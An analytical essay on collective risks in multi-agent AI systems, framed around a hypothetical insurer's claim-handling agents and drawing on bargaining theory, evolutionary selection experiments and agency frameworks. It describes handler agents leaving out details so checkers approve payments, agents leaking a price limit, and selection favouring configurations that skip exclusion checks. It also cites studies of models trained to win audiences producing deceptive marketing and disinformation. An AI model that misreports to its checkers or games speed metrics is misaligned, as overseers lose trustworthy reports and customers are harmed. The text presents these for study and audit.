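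The insurer's handlers and checkers work in the same way, with the handler reading the documents and the checker relying on the handler's summary. If the insurer scores handlers by how many payments their checkers approve, a handler can raise its score by leaving out a detail that might lead the checker to reject a payment.

To test for this, the assessor can compare old summaries with the original documents and note whether each error made approval more or less likely. Careless paraphrasing should produce errors in both directions. If 24 of 30 errors favour approval, chance is a poor explanation, because errors equally likely to go either way would lean that far towards approval less than once in a thousand tries. The pattern doesn't prove a motive, because a model may just tend to write tidy stories, but the insurer would need to correct it either way.

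### Bargaining over a repair

The insurer can order its own agents, but not a repair firm's agent, to disclose facts. Only the coordinator knows the most the insurer would pay, and only the firm's agent knows what the job costs. Each has a reason to withhold its number, because the other side would use it against them.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this kind of secrecy has an unavoidable price. They consider one buyer and one seller of a single item. Each knows its own value for the item and treats the other's as an independent random draw. An ideal bargaining procedure would meet four conditions:

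- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part, whatever its own value.
- Each side does best by reporting its value honestly, provided the other does.
- No outsider adds money.

By the theorem, no procedure meets all four conditions if the two ranges of possible values overlap and every value within each range can occur. The honesty condition isn't restrictive, because for any bargaining game in which each side plays its best strategy against the other's, there is an honest-reporting procedure with the same outcomes. The theorem therefore also covers haggling by message.

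The standard case puts a number on the loss. Let *v* be the most the repair is worth to the insurer and *c* what it costs the firm, in units of £1,000, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If every worthwhile repair went ahead, the average gain per negotiation would be

$$\int_0^1\!\int_0^v (v-c)\,dc\,dv = \tfrac{1}{6}$$

But a firm with low costs can pretend they are high, and an insurer that values a repair highly can pretend to value it little. To make honesty worthwhile, the procedure has to leave each side a profit. Over the deals that go through, the firm's average profit must be at least the average of *c*, and the insurer's must be at least the average of 1 − *v*. Each deal produces only *v* − *c* for the two to share. Without a subsidy, the average of *v* − *c* must therefore be at least the average of 1 − (*v* − *c*), so it must be at least 1/2.

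If every worthwhile repair went ahead, the average of *v* − *c* would be only 1/3, so some repairs have to fall through. It costs least to lose those with the smallest gains. If a repair goes ahead only when *v* − *c* is at least *t*, the average gap is (1 + 2*t*)/3, and this reaches 1/2 at *t* = 1/4. The average gain is then

$$\int_{1/4}^1 d\,(1-d)\,\mathrm{d}d = \tfrac{9}{64}$$

where *d* is the gap *v* − *c*. That is about 84% of 1/6, or £141 per negotiation instead of £167. About 44% of worthwhile repairs fall through, but they are the least valuable ones.

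A simple procedure reaches this limit. Both sides name a price simultaneously, and if the insurer's offer is at least as high as the firm's, they trade at the average of the two. In equilibrium the firm asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4 and the insurer offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12. Suppose a repair costs the firm £500 and is worth £700 to the insurer. The firm asks for £583 and the insurer offers £550, so they don't trade and lose a £200 gain. To make every worthwhile deal happen, an outsider would have to pay a subsidy averaging 1/6, as large as the whole gain from trade.

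The loss disappears if every repair is worth more to the insurer than it could possibly cost the firm, because both sides would accept any price in between. The loss also shrinks when many buyers and sellers compete, so the insurer should probably ask several of its nine firms for prices before it settles with one.

A less obvious remedy is for each side to know less about its own value or cost. In an example from Schottmüller's *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade* (2023), the buyer learns only whether its value is above 1/3 and the seller only whether its cost is below 2/3. They trade at 1/2 when both answers are yes. This recovers 88.9% of the full gain, more than the best procedure manages when both sides know their exact values, because each has less to hide. Schottmüller estimates numerically that the best choice of signals would recover 97.5%. A company can limit its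 agent's knowledge in this way by deciding exactly what the agent reads, whereas people can't easily forget what a job costs them. But both companies would have to do so, and each would have to trust that the other had.

The theorem concerns deals that don't happen. An experiment by Huang and colleagues also looked at how the two sides divide the gain when a deal does happen. A supplier agent and a purchaser agent had ten rounds to agree on a price. In one setting the supplier's cost was 40 and the purchaser's limit 120, and in the other they were 70 and 150. The supplier had either no extra information, a vague hint that the purchaser was in a hurry, confirmation of the hurry and of the lack of alternative suppliers, or the purchaser's actual limit. The supplier's share of the gain, at price *p*, was

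$$I = \frac{p-c}{m-c}$$

where *m* is the purchaser's limit. The highest shares came when the supplier knew the limit. They were 0.56 in one setting, a price of about 85, and 0.68 in the other, a price of about 124. A ruthless supplier that knew the limit would have taken nearly everything, so these agents were surprisingly mild.

Partial information had no consistent effect. The vague hint slightly lowered the supplier's share in one setting and raised it in the other. Huang and colleagues report that agreements almost vanished in one of the intermediate conditions. That result needs repeating before anyone relies on it, because each condition had only three runs and the chart of agreements doesn't show which group of runs belongs to which condition.

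The insurer's practical concern is that the coordinator may reveal its price limit to the firms. The assessor can put an invented limit in the coordinator's instructions, run trial negotiations and search its messages to the firms for the number, or for hints such as "we're almost at our maximum". If the invented limit leaks, the insurer can keep the real one out of the coordinator's instructions and have a simple program accept or reject each price.

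### Unequal information with only one agent

Information asymmetry already exists between a single agent and its principal. A lone handler has read documents that the insurer's staff haven't, and people have always faced the same problem when hiring others. One could therefore object that information asymmetry isn't a collective property, because it is defined and nontrivial for one agent.

The objection is partly right. Asymmetry needs two parties, but one can be a person, and a handler could mislead a human manager with the same selective summary. Whether a single-agent version like this disqualifies a property is a question that also applies to other properties.

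Even so, several agents add problems that one agent doesn't have. A lone agent asked why it paid a claim can draw on everything that went into the decision, but none of the insurer's 21 agents can. With one agent and one principal, a fact can be known to the agent, the principal or both, but with 21 agents there are over two million combinations of agents that might know it. Oversight also changes, because the checker is itself an agent and knows less than the handler it oversees. In the restricted-records workflow, the assistant between the specialist and the person forwarded 70 of the 73 improper disclosures it received.

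The insurer's ability to fix the problem also depends on who owns the agent. The insurer can read everything its own handlers read, so finding out what they know mostly takes staff time. It can't read what a repair firm's agent reads, and the firm can't inspect the coordinator.

The run with one fully informed agent helps separate the two kinds of problem. For the claimants' ring, which sends one small fraud to each handler, the assessor can give all sixteen claims to one agent. If that agent spots the ring and the handlers don't, the division of information caused the loss. If it also misses the ring, the insurer would have had the same problem with a single agent.

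## Identifying what the environment selects for

The agent count, the map of links, the similarity tests and the table of who knows what describe the insurer's system at one moment. They can't show selection pressure, which acts over time as some agents or behaviours spread and others disappear. Two insurers could run identical systems today and very different ones in three months if one keeps the handlers that settle claims correctly and the other keeps those that settle them fast.

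Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, list three conditions for evolution, taken from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Members of a population must vary, they must pass on their traits, and some traits must be more likely to spread than others. The insurer's sixteen handlers share one set of instructions, so for now there is nothing to select among. Selection can begin once the insurer tries different instructions, keeps the ones it likes and edits copies of them to make new ones.

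### Training, choice and imitation

Hammond and colleagues regard training as the most salient selection pressure on today's strongest models. Gradient descent changes a model's internal numbers step by step to improve its score on some objective. When agents train together, each also adapts to the others. In a 2019 experiment by Baker and colleagues, agents that played hide-and-seek against one another learned to use tools and coordinate.

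Selection continues after training ends. Developers replace models that perform badly, users switch to assistants that serve them better, and regulators ban some systems. Agents and their owners can also imitate one another, for instance by copying a prompt that works. This requires no retraining, so a behaviour can spread quickly through a population of agents.

Hammond and colleagues distinguish selection from competition. If the insurer published a weekly ranking of its handlers but never changed their instructions or their share of the claims, the handlers would compete without the population changing.

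### The replicator rule

Suppose the insurer tries several configurations (versions of the handler's instructions) and each week routes more claims to whichever closes them fastest. One configuration starts with 10% of the claims. It doesn't check claims against the policy's exclusions, and it closes 20% more claims an hour than the others.

If the insurer adjusts each configuration's share in proportion to its speed, the shares follow the *replicator rule* from evolutionary game theory, the study of how strategies spread through populations:

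$$x_i(t+1) = x_i(t)\,\frac{f_i}{\bar f}, \qquad \bar f = \sum_j x_j(t) f_j$$

Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is a configuration's share, *f*<sub>i</sub> is its speed, and the average speed weights each configuration by its share. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026) sums up the rule as "Grow what is above average". In the first week the average speed is 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.02, so the quick configuration's share rises to 0.1 × 1.2 / 1.02, or 11.8%.

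Dividing the rule for one configuration by the rule for another cancels the average, so the odds of the quick configuration against the rest multiply by 1.2 every week. The odds start at 1 to 9 and must grow ninefold to become even. Since 1.2 to the power of 12 is about 8.9, the quick configuration handles half of all claims after about 12 weeks and 90% after about 24.

Average speed rises by about 8% over those 12 weeks, which would probably please the insurer. If the quick configuration pays 10% of claims wrongly and the others 2%, the share of wrong payments rises from 2.8% to 6%, but customers rarely appeal an overpayment. An assessor who visited in week 6 would see the quick configuration handling a quarter of the claims but couldn't tell whether its share was rising or falling.

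With two dated records, the assessor can run the calculation backwards:

$$w = \left(\frac{\text{odds at week } t}{\text{odds at week } 0}\right)^{1/t}$$

A share that grows from 10% to 25% in six weeks has tripled its odds, which is a factor of about 1.20 per week. This factor measures the strength of selection even if nobody wrote down the routing rule.

Treating the advantage as a constant 20% is a simplification. It may shrink if reopened claims start to count against the quick configuration, and it may depend on which other configurations are in use. In one game from *CoopEval* (2026), a test of cooperation among language models, Qwen-30B scored second-best in an evenly mixed group but finished second-worst after replicator dynamics had changed the mix.

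Chance also matters more in a small population. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) explains that when members of a finite population imitate one another, the size of the payoffs sets the strength of selection. With tiny payoffs, the outcome is close to random drift. With sixteen handlers and noisy closing times, a rise from 10% to 25% could be partly luck. The insurer can measure how large chance changes get by running a test copy in which claims move between configurations at random.

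### Records that show selection

The assessor needs records that cover months:

| Record | What it shows | Example from the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement and routing rules | How often the mix changes, and how sharply | Weekly, in proportion to speed; sending every claim to the fastest configuration would finish the takeover in one week |
| Metrics used to keep or drop agents | The direction of selection | Claims closed per hour |
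| Version history, with dates and the parent of each version | What varies, and which versions have descendants | Most current instructions descend from one quick version |
| Versions that the insurer dropped | Whether the real metric matches the stated one | Staff say that accuracy matters, but every dropped version was slow |
| Scores on qualities that no metric rewards | Side effects | Wrong payments in a monthly sample |

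Auditors often rely on model cards, which describe a trained system as it was before release. Hammond and colleagues think adaptive groups of agents need newer kinds of documentation. They mention reward reports, which record what a learning system optimises and how that changes, and ecosystem graphs, which track how models and the products built on them depend on one another.

### When a market charges for words

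A recent experiment closely resembles the insurer's case. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave populations of 20 agents arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their instructions. An agent went bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The experimenters then replaced it with a new agent, which received a reworded copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable survivors.

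In one market, agents earned 100 units for any answer and paid a fine of 500 if it was wrong. The other market had no fine but charged agents one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. A third version had no payments, and the experimenters removed two agents at random each round. They ran each version ten times.

| Version | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
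|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random removal | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy collapsed even though the charge per token did not depend on it. Agents that wrote out their working got more answers right, and the correlation between tokens and accuracy was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. But a 309-token answer lost 209 units, enough to bankrupt a new agent that started with 1,000 units in about five rounds. The surviving instructions included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder, so selection can also produce the similarity that makes errors correlated.

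The agents had no memory, and the experimenters never told them about the payment rules or gave them feedback, so an assessor who examined each agent for bad intentions would have found none. The version with random removal is a useful control. Its rise in accuracy wasn't statistically significant, but it may mean that the model doing the rewording tends to add advice such as checking one's work. If so, the charge per token overcame a drift in the opposite direction.

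The experiment used one model on one kind of task, with extended reasoning switched off, and its second market paid for wrong answers. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that bad agents should do worse where somebody verifies the work, but the insurer pays for some wrong answers because nobody looks for overpayments.

They present the result as evidence in a dispute about whether AI systems will evolve in dangerous ways. One sceptic, the philosopher Maarten Boudry, has compared such systems to domesticated animals rather than feral ones. The insurer's handlers are domesticated in that sense, because its staff choose which to keep. But domestication can still produce harmful traits. Breeders who selected pugs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe.

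### Whether cooperation survives selection

Vallinder and Hughes ran an early experiment on this question in 2024. Twelve agents played 12 rounds of the Donor Game, in which one player gives up some of its resources and its partner receives twice that amount. Everybody gets richer if everybody gives, but each player does better by keeping what it has. No pair met twice, so giving could benefit a player only through its reputation, and donors saw a short record of what the recipient and its earlier partners had done. The experiment ran for ten generations. The six richest agents survived each one, and six new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' advice.

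On average, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents grew richer from one generation to the next, while groups of GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash agents didn't. All three models are old now. Cooperation among the Claude agents grew in three of five runs, where first-generation agents gave away 50% to 54% of their resources on average, and failed in the two where they gave 44% and 47%. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but they suggest that small differences at the start can decide the outcome.

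When donors could also spend resources to punish a recipient, Claude's groups did somewhat better, while Gemini's did much worse because its agents punished too often. Vallinder and Hughes couldn't rule out that Claude writes more generous strategies each time it revises one, regardless of which agents survive. Their experiment had no neutral version like the one Pilgrim and colleagues later used.

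Results from newer studies differ in how worrying they are. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, had four newer models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each side gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Populations of 12 then evolved until one attitude was left. With equal numbers at the start, aggressive strategies won only 2% to 27% of runs, depending on the model and prompt, compared with the 33% expected by chance. When eight of the 12 started aggressive and a tenth of moves went wrong at random, aggressive strategies won 52% to 77% of runs, around the 67% expected by chance. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models, although its predecessor GPT-4o had been the least cooperative in the Donor Game. An assessor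 therefore shouldn't assume that a result for an older model holds for a newer one from the same company.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users, each with an assistant playing a strategy that a language model had written under either a "Selfish" or a "Collective" instruction. Users compared results with random peers and tended to copy the more successful ones. In the public goods game, players pay into a pot that doubles and is then split equally. In the collective risk game, half the players must contribute to avert a disaster, and in the common pool game they harvest a stock that regrows. After 2,000 generations the results were:

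| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible total to 100% for the best. Selfish assistants dominated all three games in groups of 64. At least in the public goods game, this is partly due to the rules. A player who contributes one unit gets half of it back in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64, so selfishness is more advantageous in the larger group whoever is playing.

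The two studies may not conflict. In a two-player game, a cooperative strategy can retaliate against a partner that defects, but players in the groups saw only how many others had cooperated, so they couldn't retaliate against a particular defector. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether the method of selection or the size of the population explains the difference. Willis and colleagues warn that they assume users care only about payoffs, with no brand loyalty or cost of switching, so the figures indicate risks and aren't forecasts.

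### Petrol prices

The insurer's nine repair firms could start a similar process by copying whichever bargaining agent earns the highest margin. The nearest evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. No public record shows which stations adopted it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for stations whose pricing changed abruptly in at least two of four ways within four weeks: the number of price changes a day, the speed of reaction to rivals, the response to oil prices, and the response to local weather. About a fifth of stations qualified.

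Stations that adopted may already have differed from the others, so the team used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted as a stand-in for a decision by headquarters. That decision should depend less on any one station's circumstances.

The 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues found that adopting algorithmic pricing raised margins by 9% for stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins rose 28% if both adopted and did not change if only one did. The estimates grew before publication. A 2023 article by two of the team, Clark and Ershov, also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, gives roughly 15% for adoption in general and almost 40% for markets of two or three stations where all adopted. In the published version, margins still rise only for stations with competitors and, in those small markets, only if every station adopts.

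This is good evidence that pricing software can soften competition, but much weaker evidence that selection caused it. Many such programs learn by repeating strategies that worked before, which is selection among strategies inside one program. Owners who keep software that raises their margins add selection among programs. But a vendor could also have written a rule that punishes price cuts, which would be design rather than selection. Where all stations had adopted the software, a station became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut immediately with its own, which fits all of these explanations. The team could see prices but not code, and didn't know which program each station used.

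The result for markets with one adopter counts against the simplest account of selection. If margins don't change until every station adopts, a lone adopter has little visible success for others to copy. It may have gained customers, but encouragement from headquarters seems a better explanation of how adoption began.

Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of pricing software to find out whether rivals use the same program. The insurer can ask its repair firms which program they use. It can also check its own records for quotes that rose together after a firm changed its software, and for price cuts that other firms matched immediately.

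### Training one model

Hammond and colleagues compare gradient descent to the development of one organism, and the choices of developers and users to the forces that decide which organisms survive. On this comparison the two are different processes, though their mathematics is very similar. This is one reply to the objection that selection pressure isn't a collective property because training puts pressure on a single model.

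A single handler might choose its method at random, using the careful one for 90% of claims and the quick one for 10%, while the insurer keeps training it to be fast. The probability of using each method then plays the role that each configuration's share of the claims played before. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this the "population-policy equivalence" and credits it to Bloembergen and colleagues. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) shows that, for a learner with a separate adjustable preference for each action, a standard form of the replicator rule and a form of reinforcement learning produce identical sequences of behaviour.

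Ordinary gradient training follows a slightly different rule, according to *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026). Its equation implies that, when two behaviours differ in reward by *s*, the logarithm of their odds changes at these rates:

$$\text{replicator: } s \qquad\qquad \text{ordinary gradient: } 2x(1-x)\,s$$

where *x* is the share of the better-rewarded behaviour. At a share of 10%, ordinary training is between five and six times slower than the replicator rule for the same step size, and at 1% it is about 50 times slower. A rare bad habit would therefore spread faster through the insurer's routing than through this kind of training.

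Competition can also put pressure on a single model. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% rise in social-media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful.

Selection pressure can therefore act on a single system, but it is harder to detect when it acts on many agents. Training changes a model, so repeating an old test can reveal the change. In the insurer's system, neither the quick configuration nor the careful ones changed between week 0 and week 12. Each would get the same test results as before, because only the proportions in which the insurer uses them have changed.

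## How published frameworks classify collective properties

An assessor who has measured the insurer's six collective properties must decide where to record them. Some researchers treat such properties as conditions around an agent and keep them out of its profile. Others add a term to the profile for an agent's interactions with other agents, or make "collective" a type of agency. Still others ask whether several agents can count as one agent, in which case the group could have its own profile.

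### Keeping collective properties out of the profile

Hammond and colleagues separate risk factors from failure modes because the factors are "largely independent of the agents' precise incentives". At the insurer, for example, missing information can cause miscoordination among the handlers, who share a goal, and conflict between the coordinator and a repair firm, whose goals differ. A list sorted only by the agents' goals would have to repeat missing information under both failures. Hammond and colleagues add that people and corporations face the same factors, and that some multi-agent risks come more from agents' incompetence or vulnerability than from their goals.

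Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make a similar distinction without arguing for it at length. In their introduction, they place accidents and malicious use at the individual level, and coordination failures, harmful competition and collusion at the collective level, citing Hammond and colleagues for the collective risks. They derive four dimensions from a comparison of seven definitions of an AI agent and present them as the core properties that make up AI agency, but none of the four is collective.

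The definitions that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compared would have allowed them to treat a group as an agent. One describes simulated townspeople who notice each other and start conversations. Another says that an agent architecture may consist of one agent or several working together. The definition from OpenAI's 2023 paper covers any system whose actions consistently serve goals over a long period without anybody specifying its behaviour in advance, and the insurer's 21 agents could fit that description as a single system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention in a footnote that philosophers have studied how collectives, from ant colonies to corporate boards, can act as coherent agents. They treat this as background, so their paper leaves open whether an assessor may apply the four scales to a group.

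### A social score for each agent

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, do put other agents into the profile. They want to know when it is possible to hold individuals responsible for what a mixed group of people and AI agents does. Their profile of an AI agent has four parts, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- **Epistemic autonomy:** how far the agent's beliefs are independent of its human supervisor's.
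- **Executive autonomy:** the probability that the agent takes an action its supervisor would be unlikely to choose.
- **Evaluative autonomy:** how far the agent's goals diverge from the supervisor's, as a share of the largest possible divergence.
- **Social autonomy:** how far the agent starts unsupervised interactions with other agents.

Social autonomy comes from a count of messages over a fixed period:

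$$\alpha^S = \frac{\text{self-initiated}}{\text{self-initiated} + \text{human-directed} + 1}$$

The 1 in the denominator keeps the fraction defined for an agent that sent no messages. Suppose the insurer lets its handlers message one another. In one week, a handler sends 300 messages to its checker, as its instructions require, and 100 to other handlers on its own initiative. Its social autonomy is 100/401, or about 0.25. Without the new permission, its social autonomy would be 0.

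Social autonomy is a grade for one member of the group. If the sixteen handlers pair off and each sends its 100 messages to one partner, every handler scores 0.25 and the group has 8 links among 120 possible pairs. If each spreads its messages over the other fifteen, every handler still scores 0.25, but all 120 pairs are linked. A handler could then pass a false rule directly to all the others, rather than only to its partner. Social autonomy measures whether an agent seeks out others unprompted, which the scales of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't, but an assessor can't work out link density or network structure from it.

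Tibebu and Shemtaga also define an index for the whole group. They average the four parts of each agent's profile, with weights, into a single autonomy score *A*. They then multiply it by the agent's number of outgoing links, *d*, relative to the best-connected agent, and average over the *k* AI agents:

$$\text{index} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} A_i\,\frac{d_i}{d_{\max}}$$

This does take the network into account, though in an odd way. Suppose all 21 of the insurer's agents have an autonomy score of 0.5 and only the links among them count. The coordinator has 20 links, each checker 5 and each handler 2, so the index is 0.09. It rises to 0.37 if all the handlers can message one another. But a ring of 21 agents, each able to message only the next, scores 0.5, the same as a full mesh. The formula considers only how many links each agent has relative to the best-connected one, and in both networks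 all agents have the same number.

### The Accountability Horizon

The main result of Tibebu and Shemtaga is a theorem about responsibility. They want any fair division of responsibility for an outcome to meet four conditions:

- An agent has a share only if its actions affected the outcome.
- No agent's share exceeds its ability to foresee the outcome.
- At least one agent has a share above some minimum.
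- The shares add up to 1.

The theorem concerns feedback loops that contain both people and AI agents, such as a doctor who corrects a diagnostic model that then advises the doctor again. Multiply each AI agent's executive autonomy by its epistemic autonomy, and let *m* be the lowest result in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in the loop can foresee its joint outcome with a probability above 1 − *m*, because everybody's prediction depends on an AI agent whose reasoning is partly hidden. If the loop has *n* members and only they can affect the outcome, their shares can add up to at most *n*(1 − *m*). They can reach 1 only if

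$$m \le 1-\frac{1}{n}$$

The *Accountability Horizon* is the right-hand side for the smallest such loop in the system. It is 0.5 for a loop of two and 0.67 for a loop of three. In the paper's example of trading agents, the smallest loop has three members and *m* is 0.62, so the shares can add up to at most 1.14. If *m* rises to 0.70, the maximum falls to 0.90, leaving at least a tenth of the responsibility unassigned. Audits can't close this gap unless they also reduce the agents' autonomy. If people review the AI agents' work and nothing flows back, the theorem doesn't apply, however autonomous the agents are.

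Tibebu and Shemtaga correctly advise avoiding small loops, since larger loops have higher thresholds, but they reverse the effect of loop size in another sentence of the same passage.

Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the result on 3,000 randomly generated groups and found no exceptions. As they acknowledge, this checks only that the model is internally consistent. Their conditions also seem too strict for the conclusion they draw. If a clerk working alone, with no AI, has a 2% chance of paying a given claim wrongly, the foreseeability condition limits the clerk's share of the responsibility to 2% and leaves 98% unassigned. The same happens with any unlikely mistake, with or without a loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this below the horizon by assuming that the contributors' abilities to foresee an outcome add up to at least 1. The theorem therefore shows that a full division is impossible above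 the horizon, given the four conditions, but not that one exists below it.

The theorem is also hard to apply to the insurer. A handler asks a customer for documents and reacts to the answer, so the two form a loop with a threshold of 0.5. But the checker can stop the payment, and the coordinator chose which handler got the claim, so the handler and the customer aren't the only ones who can affect the payment. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that every mixed loop produces an outcome that only its members can affect, but in their proof they overlook messages that enter the loop from outside, as the coordinator's do.

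The threshold depends only on executive and epistemic autonomy, not social autonomy. An agent that starts all its own conversations is therefore equivalent in the theorem to one that starts none, if their executive and epistemic scores match. Network structure has a large effect through the size of the loop, which isn't in any agent's profile.

### Individual or collective as a type of agency

The agentic profiles of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe how much of each capacity a system has, but not what type of agent it is. Starting from this gap, *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) classifies agency by nature (moral or legal), mode (individual or collective) and locus (human or non-human), which gives eight combinations. Legal agency here means the ability to create, change or end rights and duties by acting. Moral agency depends on an agent's inner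 motives, especially its intentions.

Fourie treats three of the combinations as conventional. A competent adult is an individual human agent in both the legal and the moral sense, and a corporation is a collective, non-human legal agent that can own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. Fourie classes the other three collective combinations as contested, including the moral agency of nations and of corporations. Fourie considers the two combinations for individual non-human agents controversial, and discusses AI systems under them.

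"Collective" is a category without degrees. Two handlers and a group of 1,200 agents would both be collective, whatever their links, models or information. The typology also can't tell an assessor whether a particular group is an agent at all, although the philosophers whom Fourie reviews offer tests:

- French argued in 1979 that a corporation is an agent because it has an internal decision structure, meaning an organisation chart and rules that turn its members' acts into a corporate decision.
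- Held argued that a random collection of people can't be morally responsible but that a collective with a decision procedure can.
- List requires states that represent how things are, states that represent how the agent would like them to be, and an ability to act on both.
- Velasquez objected that only a corporation's members have intentions, and that people merely speak as if the corporation had some too.

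The results of French's and Held's tests depend partly on a group's structure. The insurer's agents would do fairly well on both, since they have a chart of 36 links and a rule that one checker's objection stops a flagged payment. Sixteen copies of the model with no links and no common rule would do badly.

Fourie's motive is accountability. Fourie cites the security incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face, and notes that nobody has attributed the unauthorised actions to a particular agent, whether the company or the developers who set up the tests. Fourie suggests that some AI systems might one day have legal agency, which would add to, not replace, the responsibility of the people behind them. The typology, however, discusses AI only as an individual, while about 700 agents joined the Hugging Face attack. A group of AI agents would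 fall into the same combination as a corporation, but that combination is conventional only because the law already recognises corporations.

### When several agents act as one

Hammond and colleagues divide emergent agency into emergent capabilities and emergent goals. Evidence for emergent capabilities is easier to find than evidence for emergent goals. They cite Jones and colleagues (2024), who study how adversaries misuse combinations of models that are each safe. The adversary supplies the goal in these cases, so they don't show an emergent goal. Finding a group of AI agents with a goal that nobody gave it requires a test for when a group has a goal.

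Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose such a test. (Hammond also led the 2025 report.) A group is a collective agent if treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal successfully predicts what it does. The members don't need a shared intention or any awareness of being a group. The test has four steps:

1. Model every agent, what it can do and what it wants.
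2. Build a simpler model in which one decision-maker with one goal replaces the group.
3. Write a translation from changes in the detailed model, such as a new preference, to changes in the simple one.
4. Check that both models predict the same behaviour after every change that the translation covers, and when nothing changes.

Their first example is a common design in machine learning called *actor-critic*. An actor chooses actions to get high ratings from a critic, and the critic tries to predict the true reward accurately. Neither part aims at the reward. Suppose action 0 leads to state 1 with a probability of 20% and action 1 with a probability of 60%, while the chance of a reward is 90% in state 1 and 10% in state 0. An accurate critic rates the actions 0.26 and 0.58, so the actor picks action 1. If the two reward probabilities are swapped, the ratings become 0.74 and 0.42, so the actor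 picks action 0. A single agent that maximised the reward would make the same choice in both cases, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this match holds for every setting of these probabilities. Existing methods for analysing one agent's incentives suggest that neither part has a reason to manipulate the state, but the pair does have one, because the state determines the reward.

Two agents with the same goal don't necessarily act as one agent. In another example, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 1 point if they both choose 0, 2 points if they both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. If each picks its best reply to the other, they can stay at 0 once both are there, because neither gains by switching alone. A single decision-maker would always choose 1 for both, so modelling the pair as a single decision-maker fails to predict what they do. That model succeeds if each agent instead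 chooses as though it moved first and the other would adapt. Two of the insurer's agents could get stuck in the same way on the worse of two conventions for recording the excess, which would be miscoordination in the taxonomy of Hammond and colleagues.

The best evidence that structure affects collective agency comes from a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in all. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and citizens differ in how much pollution they want. Jørgensen and colleagues changed the citizens' preferences, worked out the resulting pollution and then tried to predict it with a model in which each country was one agent. They compared the errors with those of a baseline that assumed the changes had no effect:

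| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens report their preferences, with payments that make honesty worthwhile | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The citizens came from the same fixed population throughout, so the decision rule explains the differences. The payment rule was certain to do well, because adding up the citizens' preferences gives a country's preferences in exactly the form that the simple model uses. The median voting result is more informative because that rule had no such guarantee. Countries under the random rule still had goals, since each decider pursues a clear goal once chosen. The rule failed because predictions made beforehand can't take into account who the decider will be.

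Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result that rules out collective agency in some cases. If every member follows a fixed policy whatever happens to the rest of the system, the group isn't an agent in any useful sense, provided that the simple model keeps all the information on which the group's decisions depend. ("Useful" is needed because any object can be described as an agent that is indifferent to everything.) The insurer's weekly routing shows that an assessor must define the group carefully. Each handler configuration stays fixed, so the handlers alone can't be a collective agent under this result. But the routing rule would shift the mix towards careful configurations if the insurer rewarded accuracy instead of speed. The handlers together with the rule might therefore pass the test for agency, with whatever the rule rewards as their goal.

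The mathematics doesn't depend on how the agents work inside, but Jørgensen and colleagues haven't tried it on language-model agents. They suggest using it to check whether AI debaters, whose rivalry is supposed to expose errors, have begun to act as a single agent, and to find out what goal a network of agents seems to pursue. For the insurer, the hard part would be the detailed model in step 1, since nobody has an equation for what a handler wants. An assessor could do without that model by making changes in a test copy and comparing the predictions of a one-goal model with a baseline, as in the table.

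In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, a position paper from IBM Research, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) grade the agency of whole systems. A system has *functional agency* if it can act towards an objective, represent how its actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. Each ability has levels. For example, a system may represent only correlations, or also the effects of its actions, or also what would have happened if it had acted otherwise. In their examples, a language model is at the lowest of these levels, a self-driving car at the middle one and a human at the highest. A thermostat has no functional agency because it can't adapt.

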